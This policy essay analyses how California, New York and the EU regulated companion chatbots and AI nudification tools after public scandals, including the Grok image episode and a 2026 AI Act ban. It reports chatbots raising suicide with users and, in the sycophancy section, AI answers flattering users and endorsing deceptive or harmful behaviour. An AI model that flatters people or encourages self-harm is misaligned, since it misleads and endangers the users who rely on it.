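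Suppose an operator detects suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations, sends 6,000 referrals, and finds 40 conversations in which the chatbot raised suicide first. Under the final law, officials receive only the number of referrals, not the other two figures, which the earlier version would have given them. If referrals rise to 9,000 the next year, users may be in more distress, the operator may have more users, or its detection may have improved. The 40 conversations would have been the best evidence of a fault in the product.

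Adam's Law followed a similar course. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. An earlier version summarized by CalMatters (2026) required auditors to send every report to the state's attorney general, who would publish an annual overview. Under the final law, the attorney general can request a report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the July draft as too burdensome, but that does not prove that they brought about this change.

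When a harm prompts a new category, someone has usually already complained or sued. The law may add another source of reports, since the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release by one of the law's authors, lists an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the attorney general.

New York requires less of operators, who must detect suicidal statements, refer the user to a crisis service, and remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day but requires no reports.

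### Undressing apps

An undressing app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. In September 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used one on more than 20 girls, and the girls' mothers organised and went to the press. EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act at the time but did not ban such apps by name. The Act required image generators to mark their output as artificial, but a label does little to help a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

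Other laws covered the images more than the tools that made them. A 2024 EU directive makes it a crime to share manipulated intimate images without consent, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content on platforms. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) used this gap to argue for a ban in the AI Act.

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its Grok chatbot an image-editing feature on the social network X. According to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, users were producing sexualised pictures of real women and girls within days, and researchers estimated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. A European Commission spokesperson called the content "clearly illegal".

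The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus the previous November without such a ban. *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that governments added one at the last minute in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the proposal. The Parliament included a similar ban in its own position. It reported approving the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there is no enforcement record yet.

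### What the ban covers

The new Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks either rule if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The table assumes that the person in the picture is an adult who has not consented.

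| Tool | Can the company sell it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing women in photographs | No | This is its purpose |
| A general image editor that does it on request and has no filters | No | The result is foreseeable and repeatable |
| The same editor with effective filters, updated when users find a way round them | Yes | Its safeguards are adequate |
| A model that does it only after significant technical changes | Probably yes | The rule covers results that need no such changes |
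| An editor that only puts people in bikinis | Yes | It shows no intimate parts |

This test applies however the provider describes its product, unlike the intended-purpose test that determines most high-risk classifications, so a company cannot avoid the ban by calling its product a general image editor. An inspector can check the product by entering the request 20 times with a consenting volunteer's photograph and counting the results.

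The preamble to the European Union's regulation expressly exempts from the ban realistic partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts. This exception protects clothing shops' try-on tools, but it is also a serious gap, because many of the Grok pictures that outraged people in January showed women in bikinis or underwear.

Euronews (2026) reported that the ban would also affect users caught making such images. This applies only to businesses and other professional users, because the Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity. A boy who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph falls under criminal law instead. The ban mainly targets the companies because, as the Parliament's negotiator Sergey Lagodinsky put it, "we cannot enforce human behaviour here".

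### Why these harms got a name

Both harms had identifiable victims, often children, and families who campaigned. But the Almendralejo case had such victims and families in 2023 and led to no ban, so they cannot be enough. In 2026, unlike in 2023, the product belonged to a famous company and produced its pictures in public. The EU was also already revising the AI Act, so governments could delay a law that industry wanted until it included the ban.

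Chatbot conversations are private, so the chatbots' part in deaths became known only when parents searched their children's accounts and lawyers included the transcripts in court filings. Without such records, legislators would have found it much harder to address the harm.

Existing law also recognized both harms. The ban on child abuse material takes its definition from a 2011 directive, and California already had an Office of Suicide Prevention to receive the reports. Legislators had to describe a new tool but did not have to persuade anyone that the result was wrong.

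### Flattery, for adults

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise its users. A Stanford study cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human answers did. A single flattering exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain they were right. Users also trusted the flattering AI more, which gives companies a reason to keep it flattering.

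Suppose a million adults each ask a chatbot about one quarrel a year, and flattery cuts the share who apologise from 50 to 45 percent. That would be 50,000 fewer apologies, but none of the people who didn't apologise could show that they would otherwise have done so. There would be no death, dated incident or shocking picture, and users would probably rate the conversations highly.

Adam's Law restricts excessive flattery only for children. SB 243's crisis rules also protect adults, but they concern suicide and self-harm. Flattering a user about a quarrel would be unlikely to meet the significant-harm test in the EU AI Act's manipulation ban.

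Lack of visibility is only part of the explanation, since 42 state attorneys general complained to AI companies about sycophancy in December 2025. Legislators may also think adults are entitled to bad advice, and a rule against chatbots telling them what they want to hear would raise hard questions about free speech. Those are good reasons to hesitate over a ban, but weaker reasons not to ask large companies to measure how often their chatbots endorse harmful plans, since measurement would restrict nobody's speech.

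### Laws written after a scandal

After the Enron accounting scandal, the legal scholar Roberta Romano criticised Congress for rushing through ready-made reforms with little evidence that they worked. Critics of AI rules written in response to scandals can add that such rules describe the last product to cause harm. New York's definition may not cover the assistant that Adam Raine used, the EU's ban leaves out bikini pictures, and California replaced its rules for minors less than a year after signing them.

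John Coffee, another legal scholar, answered Romano that lawmakers rarely pass such reforms at any other time. A narrow category can also be quick. The undressing ban took less than nine months from the Council's first text to its start date, while the high-risk rules will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed advantage of a narrow category, because the ban needed no technical standards and could use the Act's existing authorities and fines. California's early revision may also favour narrow laws, since it shows that legislators can correct them.

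The reply is stronger for the undressing ban than for the chatbot laws. Officials can test an image editor in an afternoon, but a chatbot may become dangerous only after months of conversation with one person, so officials depend on the operator's records. California removed some of the most useful parts of those records.

Narrow rules go out of date more slowly if officials can update them without a new law. The New York bill for minors would let the attorney general add unsafe design features by regulation. The European Commission reviews the EU's bans every year, but only the Parliament and the Council can change them, so closing the bikini gap would take another amending law.
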